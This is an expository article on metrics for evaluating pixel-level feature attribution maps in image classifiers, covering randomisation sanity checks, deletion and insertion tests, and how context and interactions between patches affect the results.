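# Evaluation metrics for pixel-level feature attribution in image classifiers and their sensitivity to context

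## What pixel importance scores are and why they need testing

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and scores each class on a fixed list, such as "golf ball" or "church". Feature attribution tries to explain one of these scores by giving every pixel a number for how much it mattered. These numbers form an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the picture.

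Dozens of methods produce attribution maps, and the maps often disagree. Krishna and colleagues ran six methods on four tasks and found that explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order (cited in Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Anyone who wants to rely on a map therefore needs a way to tell good maps from bad ones, which evaluation metrics are meant to provide. Most metrics alter the image and measure how the classifier's output changes. But the effect of altering one pixel depends on which other pixels are visible at the time, so two metrics that both seem sensible can rate the same map in opposite ways.

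### From pixels to a class score

A colour picture enters the network as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. Layer after layer of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions turns that list into one real number per class, the logit of the class. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A logit and a probability can respond differently to the same change. Suppose three classes have logits 4, 2 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 0.87. If removing a pixel lowers the second logit from 2 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of the first class rises to 0.96. The pixel was therefore irrelevant to the first class if we go by its logit, but evidence against it if we go by its probability. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022)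 explains the logit, while other work explains the probability. The model score is whichever of the two is being explained, always for one fixed class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the choice between tracking the predicted class and the true class among the decisions that affect a test's outcome.

An attribution method takes a model, a picture and a class, and returns one number per input value. (For colour pictures, Gevaert and colleagues average the three numbers that belong to each pixel.) The resulting map concerns only this model's score for this class on this picture. It does not show which pixels carry information about the class in general. A network may ignore an informative region, or rely on an uninformative one because it has overfitted its training data, and a correct map would show either behaviour.

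### The methods under comparison

Gradient saliency goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It scores each pixel by the derivative of the model's output with respect to that pixel, often taking the absolute value. The derivative measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed very slightly. Where the output has levelled off, the derivative is small, even for a pixel that contributed a lot to the output reaching that level.

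Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this levelling-off by starting from a baseline picture x', for instance a black one, and adding up gradients along the straight line from x' to the actual picture x. With f for the model score, pixel i receives

(x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

and the scores of all pixels sum to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness.

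Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model score at the output and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, a rule splits the incoming amount among the units in the layer below while keeping the total fixed, so the pixel scores add up to the model score. LRP has several variants, which use different rules.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose units form a set of coarse grids over the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the model's score with respect to that grid, sums the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map shows regions rather than individual pixels, because each cell in a 14 × 14 grid may cover 16 × 16 pixels.

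Occlusion methods cover part of the picture and record the change in the output, as Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Later variants search for the mask that changes the output most.

Two other methods modify the gradient. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each nonlinear unit during the backward pass.

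### Removing a pixel by replacing it

A network takes a fixed number of inputs, so removing a pixel means replacing its value, for example with a mean colour or the value from a blurred copy of the image. Researchers disagree about which replacement to use.

The notation comes from cooperative game theory. Let N be the set of all features of the picture, where a feature is either a single pixel or a patch of neighbouring pixels that the experimenter treats as one. A coalition S is a subset of N that stays visible while the other features are replaced. The value function v(S) is the model's score for the resulting picture, so v(N) is the score of the untouched picture and v(∅) is the score when all features are replaced. If the baseline of integrated gradients serves as the replacement, completeness means that the importance scores sum to v(N) − v(∅).

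The coalition T already visible when patch i is added is its context, and the marginal effect of i in that context is

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

Occluding one patch of an otherwise intact picture measures this quantity only in the context where every other patch is present. A picture cut into 14 × 14 patches has 2^196 coalitions, roughly 10^59, so any practical test covers only a tiny fraction of them.

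### Why looking at a map is not enough

Pixel importance scores are hard to check because there are no known correct scores to compare them with. A person can point to the bird in a photograph, but not to the pixels that led the network to its score for "bird". People instead check whether the map of scores makes sense to them, and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be badly misleading. They compared the maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier, and the two looked strikingly similar. Viewers expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the bird's edges, so they easily mistake an edge drawing for an explanation.

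A very small network is enough to explain where the edges in a gradient map come from. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the model does, and a viewer cannot check it by eye. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* gives a demanding definition, under which a map should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing the map looks to people. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a case where the two differed. Maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fitted tightly around the fingers, while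 plain Grad-CAM spread over the whole hand and somewhat beyond. When the experimenters kept only the Grad-CAM++ region and masked the rest, the classifier's confidence fell by 97.4% on average, and they concluded that the neater maps were less faithful. Some of that fall may be due to the masking itself, since a few fingers cut out of their surroundings are an unusual input for any classifier, but the neatness of the maps was clearly not evidence that they were faithful.

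A stable map changes little when the picture changes little, but stability alone is not enough, because a map that gives the same scores to every picture is perfectly stable and uninformative. Agreement with the outline of the object is not enough either. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and score badly against an outline of the boat. The mammography audit *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) separately measures whether the classifier uses the lesion. It fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the drop in the model score with the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

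### Randomising the network's parameters

Adebayo and colleagues also proposed a check that doesn't require knowing the correct importance scores. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, with random ones in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the input. After each step they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change, because by the last step all the learned weights are gone.

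By their account, gradient and Grad-CAM maps passed. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed at any stage of randomisation. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The shape of the bird in the example picture survived several steps of randomisation, as did the ranking of pixels by absolute score, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply a gradient by pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map even when the gradient is random. Grad-CAM's result also depended on the measure of similarity. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

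Other researchers later used the check to rank methods and discard some of them. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argued that the check does not justify these uses. They first compared it with another test, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded the fall in the model score. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, although they do poorly under randomisation.

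They give two reasons for the conflict. One lies in the measure of similarity. SSIM is a product, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have zero covariance, so their similarity is close to zero, which under this check counts as an excellent result. Gradients of deep networks behave a good deal like noise, and the check rewards them for it.

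The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the intact lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the random layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay dominant. A theorem in the paper shows that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, the logits before and after randomising a layer remained visibly correlated. A complete change in the map would then be inaccurate, because the network had changed only in part.

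The conflict with the blurring test does not by itself show which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues concede that their blurring test produces partly implausible images and that its results depend on how the images are altered. Their argument about noise is stronger because it does not rely on any occlusion test. They accept that a map should respond to the model's parameters, but conclude that the check can give only a yes-or-no result.

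Later work supports this reading. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks with several objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two fixes to the test. The first averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing. Gradient methods then did worse, as expected from the argument about noise, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise seems to explain some of the differences but not most of them. The second fix replaced similarity with a measure of how much the entropy of the scores rises once every weight is random. It moved guided backpropagation above the gradient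 methods, the reverse of the 2018 order. All the methods they tested changed to some degree, so all pass the yes-or-no version of the test.

Researchers still run the check but give its result less weight. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges the criticism, even though one of the paper's own methods produced almost identical maps after the last three layers were randomised.

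### The families of test

Randomisation checks alter the model and check whether the map changes. Most other tests leave the trained model unchanged. Ranking tests remove or insert pixels in the order of their scores and record the model's output at each step. Stricter tests check whether the size of the scores, as well as their order, matches the change in output when pixels are removed. Retraining tests do change the model, because they train a new classifier on the altered pictures and measure how accurate it becomes. Coalition-averaged measures compare a pixel's score with its marginal effect averaged over many contexts. In tests with planted evidence, the experimenter constructs the pictures or the training data so that the relevant pixels are known in advance. Localisation tests compare the map with the outline of the object. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution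 Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the "pointing game", in which the highest-scoring pixel only has to fall inside a box around the object. Stability tests make small changes to the picture and measure how much the map changes, and complexity tests favour maps that concentrate on few pixels.

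## How a pixel's effect depends on the rest of the image

A patch's marginal effect on an image classifier's score depends on its context, the set of other patches that are visible. In an image of n patches, each patch has 2^(n−1) possible contexts, with one marginal effect for each. Some papers, including *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021), call these effects marginal contributions. If each patch had the same effect in every context, the score would be a sum with one term per patch, and a test could use whichever context was convenient.

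### A picture with three patches

Suppose a picture of a cat has three patches. A and B each show an ear, and the network needs only one ear. C shows some fur, which adds a little whatever else is visible. The eight coalitions have these scores:

| Visible patches | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model score | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

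A is worth 6 if B is hidden and 0 if B is visible, and the same holds for B with respect to A. C is worth 2 in every context. There are two obvious ways to measure the importance of a single patch, and here they disagree:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score on removing the patch from the full picture | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rise in score on adding the patch to an empty picture | 6 | 6 | 2 |

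Removal ranks C first and addition ranks it last. Both measurements are correct, but they measure C's marginal effect in different contexts. Occlusion, which removes patches from the full picture, would give each ear a score of 0, although hiding both together lowers the model's score from 8 to 2.

### Redundancy, mutual need and changes of sign

The two ears are redundant because either one is enough. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, built a task in which some redundancy is certain. Each picture holds four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid, and its label is the sum of the distinct digits, so a second 7 adds nothing once the first is visible. They then uncovered the digits in order of importance. With two or three digits visible, the network was more accurate when the order accounted for overlap between digits than when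 it came from scoring each digit separately.

Ordinary photographs contain redundancy too. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal sufficient sets. The patches in such a set, shown alone, give the network at least 90% of its confidence in the full picture, and no smaller part of the set does. For 80% of the pictures, ten patches or fewer were enough for VGG, a convolutional network. Some pictures had several quite different sets; VGG could recognise one goldfinch from any of three regions. It is unclear how common this is, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. One set of results gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per picture under the widest search, while another has 79% of pictures with only one set, which implies an average of about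 1.2.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object that a confidence threshold does not guarantee that the network still picks the same class. They searched instead for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the top class. Over 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, this set averaged from 5% of the picture for one ConvNeXt network to 25% for one Inception network. So once the right pixels are visible, the top class does not depend on the rest. But the rest might also be enough to produce that class on its own, and confidence may be much lower when only the smallest set is visible.

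In the opposite pattern, A and B raise the score only when both are present. If they score 0 separately and 6 together, adding either to an empty image leaves the score unchanged, while removing either from the full image lowers it by 6. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) describes the search method that Kelly and colleagues used, which allows for such cases. It cuts the image into four pieces and tests their combinations, in case no single piece produces the class.

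*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) gives indirect evidence that the effects of distant patches depend on each other. The experimenters restricted which patches could exchange information inside DINOv2, a vision transformer that divides a picture into 16 × 16 patches. Links between patches more than two steps apart were both necessary and sufficient for the network's response to overall shape. The experiment cut links inside the network but left all the patches visible, so it does not measure marginal effects directly. But if recognising a shape requires combining distant parts, those parts should contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions.

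Networks differ in how strictly they depend on patches appearing together and in how much they rely on alternative sets of patches. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, found minimal sufficient sets of patches for 5,000 pictures and then deleted patches from them one at a time. In VGG-19, an average of 330 of the reduced sets per picture kept at least half of the full picture's confidence, compared with 7,268 in the transformer Swin-T and 5,360 in ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network. VGG-19 therefore depends quite strictly on the patches in a set appearing together, while the other two networks lose confidence gradually as patches are removed. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the type of normalisation layer rather than to the transformer's attention mechanism. Their counts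 support less well their claim that older convolutional networks rely on several alternative sets, since VGG-19 had 6.9 sets per picture and Swin-T had 8.9.

A patch can also raise the score in one context and lower it in another. Let A now be a cat's face and B a lead. The lead alone raises the score for "cat" from 0 to 2 because it suggests a pet. The face alone scores 8, but the two together score 4, because a lead beside an animal's face is evidence for "dog". The marginal effect of B is +2 in an empty picture and −4 beside the face. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, measured such changes in trained networks.

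### Interactions as differences of differences

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. For two patches, it is the marginal effect of A with B visible, minus the marginal effect of A with B hidden:

[v(AB) − v(B)] − [v(A) − v(∅)] = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

For the two ears this is (6 − 6) − (6 − 0) = −6. Exchanging A and B gives the same number. The general formula, which Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use under its game-theoretic name, the Harsanyi dividend, covers a set T of any size:

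d(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} (−1)^{|T|−|S|} v(S)

A single patch counts as a set of one, so d(A) = v(A) − v(∅). In the cat picture, the only nonzero interactions are d(A) = 6, d(B) = 6, d(C) = 2 and d(AB) = −6. A coalition's score is the sum of the interactions of all its subsets, so the full picture scores 6 + 6 + 2 − 6 = 8.

In this formula, the marginal effect of a patch depends on context because it equals the patch's own term plus all its interactions with patches in the context. Patch A has an effect of 6 in an empty picture and 6 − 6 = 0 beside B, because the interaction between A and B is −6. A patch has the same effect in every context only if all its interactions with other patches are zero.

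Features that need each other have a positive interaction and redundant features have a negative one, but a negative interaction does not prove redundancy. The face and the lead have an interaction of 4 − 8 − 2 + 0 = −6, the same as the two ears, although the lead cannot replace the face. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) therefore uses a separate redundancy score, which is high only if each feature is nearly sufficient alone and the two together score about the same as the stronger one.

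The list of interactions also depends on which kinds of interaction are allowed. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) allows two kinds. An AND interaction takes effect when all its patches are visible, and an OR interaction takes effect when any of them is. The ears then need one entry, an OR interaction worth 6, instead of three entries worth 6, 6 and −6. Both lists reproduce all eight scores. Zheng and colleagues prefer the mixture of AND and OR interactions that leaves the fewest sizeable effects, so their list is a compact description of the network's scores but not the only possible one.

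Every set of pixels in an image is a possible interaction, so there are far too many to compute. Mehrotra and colleagues narrow the search by looking for pairs of pixels with a large mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j, which is the same difference of differences for very small changes. They then merge these pairs into larger sets. They do not use the derivative to measure a set's importance, because it vanishes where the model's output has levelled off.

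### Interactions at a fixed context size

The interaction between two patches can depend on what else is visible. Suppose the cat's whiskers, patch D, can also replace an ear. When no other patch is visible, A and B still interact by −6. When D is visible, neither ear adds anything, alone or together, so their interaction is 0.

To study this dependence, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, start from the interaction of patches i and j in a context S:

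Δv(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

They then average it over all contexts that contain exactly m patches, and write the result as I^(m)(i, j). They call m the order of the interaction. Elsewhere "order" usually means the number of patches that interact, but here that number is always two, and m counts the other patches that are visible. With n patches in total, these averages and the separate effects add up exactly to the score of the full picture:

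v(N) = v(∅) + Σ_i [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σ_m Σ_{i≠j} (n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)) · I^(m)(i, j)

In the three-patch picture, the separate effects add up to 14. The interaction between the ears, A and B, is −6 both in the empty context and beside C. Weighted by 1/3 and 1/6, these two values add up to −3. The sum counts the pair twice, as (A, B) and as (B, A), so the total is 14 − 6 = 8.

Deng and colleagues estimated these quantities for the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, on ImageNet and two datasets of smaller images. They divided each image into 16 × 16 patches, replaced hidden patches with the average pixel value and used the log-odds of the true class as the model score. For each context size, they averaged the absolute value of I^(m) over patch pairs and images. The resulting curve was U-shaped, with strong interactions when fewer than about a tenth or more than nine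 tenths of the patches were visible as context, and weak ones when about half were. They contrast this with people, who in their view learn little from a few scattered patches or from the last few patches of a nearly complete image, and much more from patches added in between.

Their explanation rests on the number of contexts. A pair of patches has C(n − 2, m) contexts of size m, by far the most when m is near the middle. If the training signals from different contexts point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and the signal for learning I^(m) is proportional to

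(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

This formula matches the measured curves well only after Deng and colleagues replaced n with a much smaller number, reasoning that a network's internal features are redundant. With 200 patches, the unadjusted formula would make the signal in the middle more than 25 orders of magnitude weaker than at m = 0.

Interactions can also be strong even when their average is weak, because I^(m) averages over contexts before taking the absolute value, so interactions of opposite sign cancel. This cancellation can be greatest at middle sizes. The curve cannot show whether two patches hardly interact when half the picture is visible or interact differently depending on which half is visible. A network can classify well without following the U. When Deng and colleagues trained VGG-16 to favour interactions at middle sizes, its accuracy on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 was 90.3%,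 against 90.5% with normal training, though AlexNet lost about two points on Tiny-ImageNet.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, later found the same curve in five vision transformers and in networks for text, three-dimensional point clouds and tabular data. It appeared by about the tenth pass through the training data and then stayed. They add that medium-sized contexts differ greatly (some contain only background, others fragments of the body) and that the joint effect of two patches fluctuates with them, which fits the idea that opposite effects cancel. Under either explanation, an interaction measured in a nearly full or nearly empty image is a poor predictor of the interaction when half the image is visible.

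### Pixels and patches

The results also depend on whether the features are pixels or patches. Suppose a network first shrinks the image by keeping only every second pixel. A skipped pixel has no effect in any coalition, even if it lies in the middle of an object that as a whole adds 10 to the score. But at least one of the object's pixels must have an effect in some coalition, because otherwise adding them one after another would never change the score, and the object would add nothing.

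Each pixel may affect the score in only a few contexts. Suppose an object has 100 pixels and the score jumps from 0 to 10 once any 50 of them are visible. Removing one pixel from the full picture doesn't change the score, and neither does adding one to an empty picture. A pixel makes a difference only if exactly 49 of the other 99 are visible, which is true of about 8% of the possible subsets of those 99. A test that alters single pixels in a full or empty picture would therefore detect no effect, even though the object entirely determines the score.

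Grouping patches also changes their total effect. If we treat the cat's two ears as one patch, its effect is 6 whether we remove it from the full picture or add it to an empty one. If we treat the ears separately, their effects add up to 0 when we remove each from the full picture and 12 when we add each to an empty one. Zheng and colleagues show that grouping can change the totals even for measures that average over contexts, such as the Shapley value. Suppose a score of 6 requires three patches together. The Shapley value splits it equally, so each patch receives 2 and any two receive 4. If we merge two of the patches, the merged patch receives only 3, because the 6 is now split between two features. They note that no theory settles whether pixels or regions are the right features for a picture.

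Occlusion maps show the same sensitivity in practice. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares maps made with different patch sizes and finds that only the larger patches bring out the main subject. Small patches miss evidence that has a substitute elsewhere in the picture. With large patches, though, many pixels share a single score. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that this can credit a pixel for interactions in which it takes no part, as when a bit of sky shares a patch with a bird's beak. Scores from different patch sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

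### Context as the scenery behind an object

In object recognition research, "context" often means the scenery around an object, such as the water around a duck. The context of a marginal effect is instead the coalition of patches visible when another patch appears or disappears. That coalition can contain parts of the object, the scenery or both, so if the patch under study is a piece of water, any visible part of the duck belongs to its context.

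Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, studied context in the sense of scenery. They used 3,602 pictures from ImageNet-9, a dataset with nine broad classes that comes in several versions with the same objects on altered backgrounds. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for three of their five networks:

| Background | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-9 | Vision transformer |
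|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| From another picture of the same class | 89.6 | 90.7 | 89.3 |
| Black | 88.1 | 84.5 | 84.9 |
| From a random class | 83.8 | 76.2 | 83.7 |
| From the next class on the list | 82.1 | 72.2 | 82.5 |

All three networks did worse with a background from a random class than with no background, so the wrong background seems to act as evidence against the correct class. Corrupting the original background with fog, snow, blur, noise or pixelation did much less harm, lowering scores by 2 to 5 points on average.

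Adhikari and colleagues then measured the share of each attribution map that fell on the background by dividing the sum of the scores outside the object's outline by the sum of all scores. With ScoreCAM, a gradient-free method related to Grad-CAM, the share stayed below 40% for the standard ResNet-50 and exceeded 60% for the one trained only on ImageNet-9. This agrees with the accuracy results, in which the second network lost more accuracy when the background changed.

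They were surprised that the background's share remained above 30% even when the background was plain black or noise, and they regard this as an error of the attribution methods. The measurement does not establish that, because they had selected pictures in which the background covered more than 30% of the pixels, so even a map with the same score everywhere would exceed that figure. Maps of the Grad-CAM type are also coarse and spill over an object's edge. A black background is not neutral either, because it gives the object a sharp silhouette to which the network may respond.

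Misclassified pictures had a background share about 20% higher than correctly classified ones. The maps explained the class the network predicted, and the background may have caused that prediction, so the higher share does not show that the maps were wrong either.

A background share describes where a map's scores fall, but not what the background contributes alongside a given part of the object. Other work measures this contribution by treating background patches like any other patches. Sumiyasu and colleagues searched a picture of a duck on the sea for a small group of patches that together gave high confidence. Their method chose some of the sea along with the duck, while Grad-CAM and Shapley values highlighted only the duck. Nagarajan and colleagues treat a background cue as a single patch and measure its marginal effect when all the rest of the picture is visible. A cue that raises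 the score when little of the object is visible may lower it when the whole object is visible.

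## Tests that remove or insert pixels in order of importance

The marginal effect of a patch depends on its context, so anyone who tests a map by removing patches has to choose contexts. In ranking tests, the attribution map itself determines them. In the most common version, the experimenter

1. sorts the pixels or patches by their scores, highest first;
2. replaces the first batch, for example with a mean colour;
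3. runs the network on the altered picture and records the model score;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 with the next batch until all the pixels, or a fixed share of them, are gone;
5. plots the model score against the share of pixels removed and takes the area under the curve.

Most-relevant-first removal (MoRF), or deletion, removes the highest-ranked pixels first. If the map ranks the pixels well, the classifier's score falls early and the area under the score curve is small. Least-relevant-first removal (LeRF) removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a good map keeps the score high for longer and gives a large area. Insertion starts from an image with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A good map should make the score rise early, which also gives a large area. None of these tests requires a known correct map, and each needs only one run of the network per batch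 of pixels.

### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced both LRP and an early form of the test, pixel flipping. The test applied to images with two-state pixels, and each step flipped one pixel to its other state.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the method to colour photographs. They divided each picture into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-scoring regions one after another with random noise, which altered 15.7% of the picture. They repeated each run ten times because the noise was random. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the picture after k replacements and L for the number of steps,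 it is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

averaged over all pictures. This is the starting score minus the average height of the curve, so a high value is good.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 pictures from each of three collections. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three, ahead of deconvolution (Zeiler and Fergus's backward projection) and gradient saliency. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, gradient maps did worse than a baseline that removed regions in random order. The advantage over random order was also much smaller for scenes than for ImageNet's pictures of objects. Samek and colleagues attribute this to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere. With such redundant evidence, removing a sixth of the picture does limited damage in any order, so the test has little power to separate good maps from bad ones.

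The names "deletion" and "insertion" come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. RISE is an attribution method that covers the picture with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible. To evaluate it, Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests to the end, until every pixel had changed. They used a constant colour as the replacement for deletion and a blurred copy of the picture for insertion. These are their results on ImageNet's validation pictures:

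| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

LIME fits a linear model to the network's responses when random segments of the picture are missing. The methods rank in the same order in all four columns, though some of the gaps are small. On VGG16, RISE beats LIME at deletion by 0.003, and RISE's deletion score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs.

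Each deletion or insertion area is the average probability over the whole run. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) interprets a deletion area of 0.27 for an albatross image more intuitively, as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network no longer recognizes the albatross at all. This interpretation is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. A curve that falls to 0.27 at the first step and stays there has nearly the same area, although the probability never reaches 0.

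### One chain of contexts

A full run that removes or inserts n patches one at a time produces n + 1 nested coalitions. Each patch changes state exactly once, so the test measures its marginal effect in only one context. With 14 × 14 patches, each patch has 2^195 possible contexts.

The map under test determines the context in which each patch's effect is measured. In deletion, the context is all the patches with lower scores, and in insertion, it is all those with higher scores. If two maps rank a patch differently, the test measures its effect in different contexts, so it doesn't compare the maps against a common set of measured effects.

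Early steps count more than late ones. Let δ_k be the marginal effect of the k-th patch that the experimenter removes, and ε_k that of the k-th patch that the experimenter inserts, each in its own context. A fall at one step lowers the score at every later step too, so summing the model score after each step gives

deletion = n · v(N) − Σ_k (n − k + 1) δ_k

insertion = n · v(∅) + Σ_k (n − k + 1) ε_k

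The first patch counts n times and the last only once. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first few steps therefore largely determine the deletion and insertion scores. These steps measure effects in a nearly complete image for deletion and a nearly empty one for insertion.

### Two tests that prefer different orders

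In the three-patch picture of a cat, the first visible ear (A or B) adds 6 to the score, the second adds nothing, and the fur (C) always adds 2. Swapping the ears changes nothing, so three orders cover all the possibilities:

| Order, highest score first | Scores during deletion | Sum (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Sum (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8, 2, 0 | 10 | 6, 6, 8 | 20 |
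| A, C, B | 8, 6, 0 | 14 | 6, 8, 8 | 22 |
| C, A, B | 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 2, 8, 8 | 18 |

The order A, C, B has the best insertion result and the worst deletion result. Once one ear has been inserted, adding the fur raises the score more than adding the second ear, which contributes nothing. In the deletion test, removing the second ear straight after the first lowers the score more than removing the fur, because the network can still recognise the cat by the remaining ear. No order is best on both tests, so improving a map can't give it the best result on both.

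In the table, ranking the patches by their effects in an empty picture gives a better deletion result than ranking them by their effects in the full picture, even though deletion starts from the full picture. The empty-picture order is A, B, C, which comes to 10, while the full-picture order is C, A, B, which comes to 12. The empty-picture order does better because the second ear is no longer redundant once the first is gone.

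Attribution methods show a similar split on real photographs. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. The paper's own method, which uses a statistical measure of dependence, did best at deletion, and RISE did best at insertion. The cat example suggests one reason: insertion favours a map that ranks different evidence early, while deletion favours one that ranks the main evidence and all its substitutes first.

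Both *Making Sense of Dependence* and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* conclude that deletion is the better test, because it examines the network near the original picture, while insertion begins near an artificial one. This argument has some force, since the early steps count most. But redundant evidence is hardest to detect when the picture is nearly full, as the example of the ears shows. The choice of test also affects how well each paper's own method appears to perform. The Sobol-based method, proposed in 2021, did worse than RISE at insertion on all four networks, scoring 0.370 against RISE's 0.546 on the first.

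### When insertion and removal visit the same pictures

Removing or inserting pixels, starting from either end of the ranking, gives only two distinct tests if missing pixels are always replaced in the same way. Gevaert and colleagues point out that inserting the k most important of d features produces the same image as removing the d − k least important ones. Inserting the most important pixels first is therefore the reverse of removing the least important first (LeRF), and inserting the least important first is the reverse of removing the most important first (MoRF).

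For the order A, B, C, LeRF removes the fur (C), then B, then A, and the scores are 6, 6 and 0. Insertion gave 6, 6 and 8. The sums, 12 and 20, differ only because the first includes the empty picture's score and the second includes the full picture's. The trapezoidal rule, which counts both end points at half weight, gives 16 for each.

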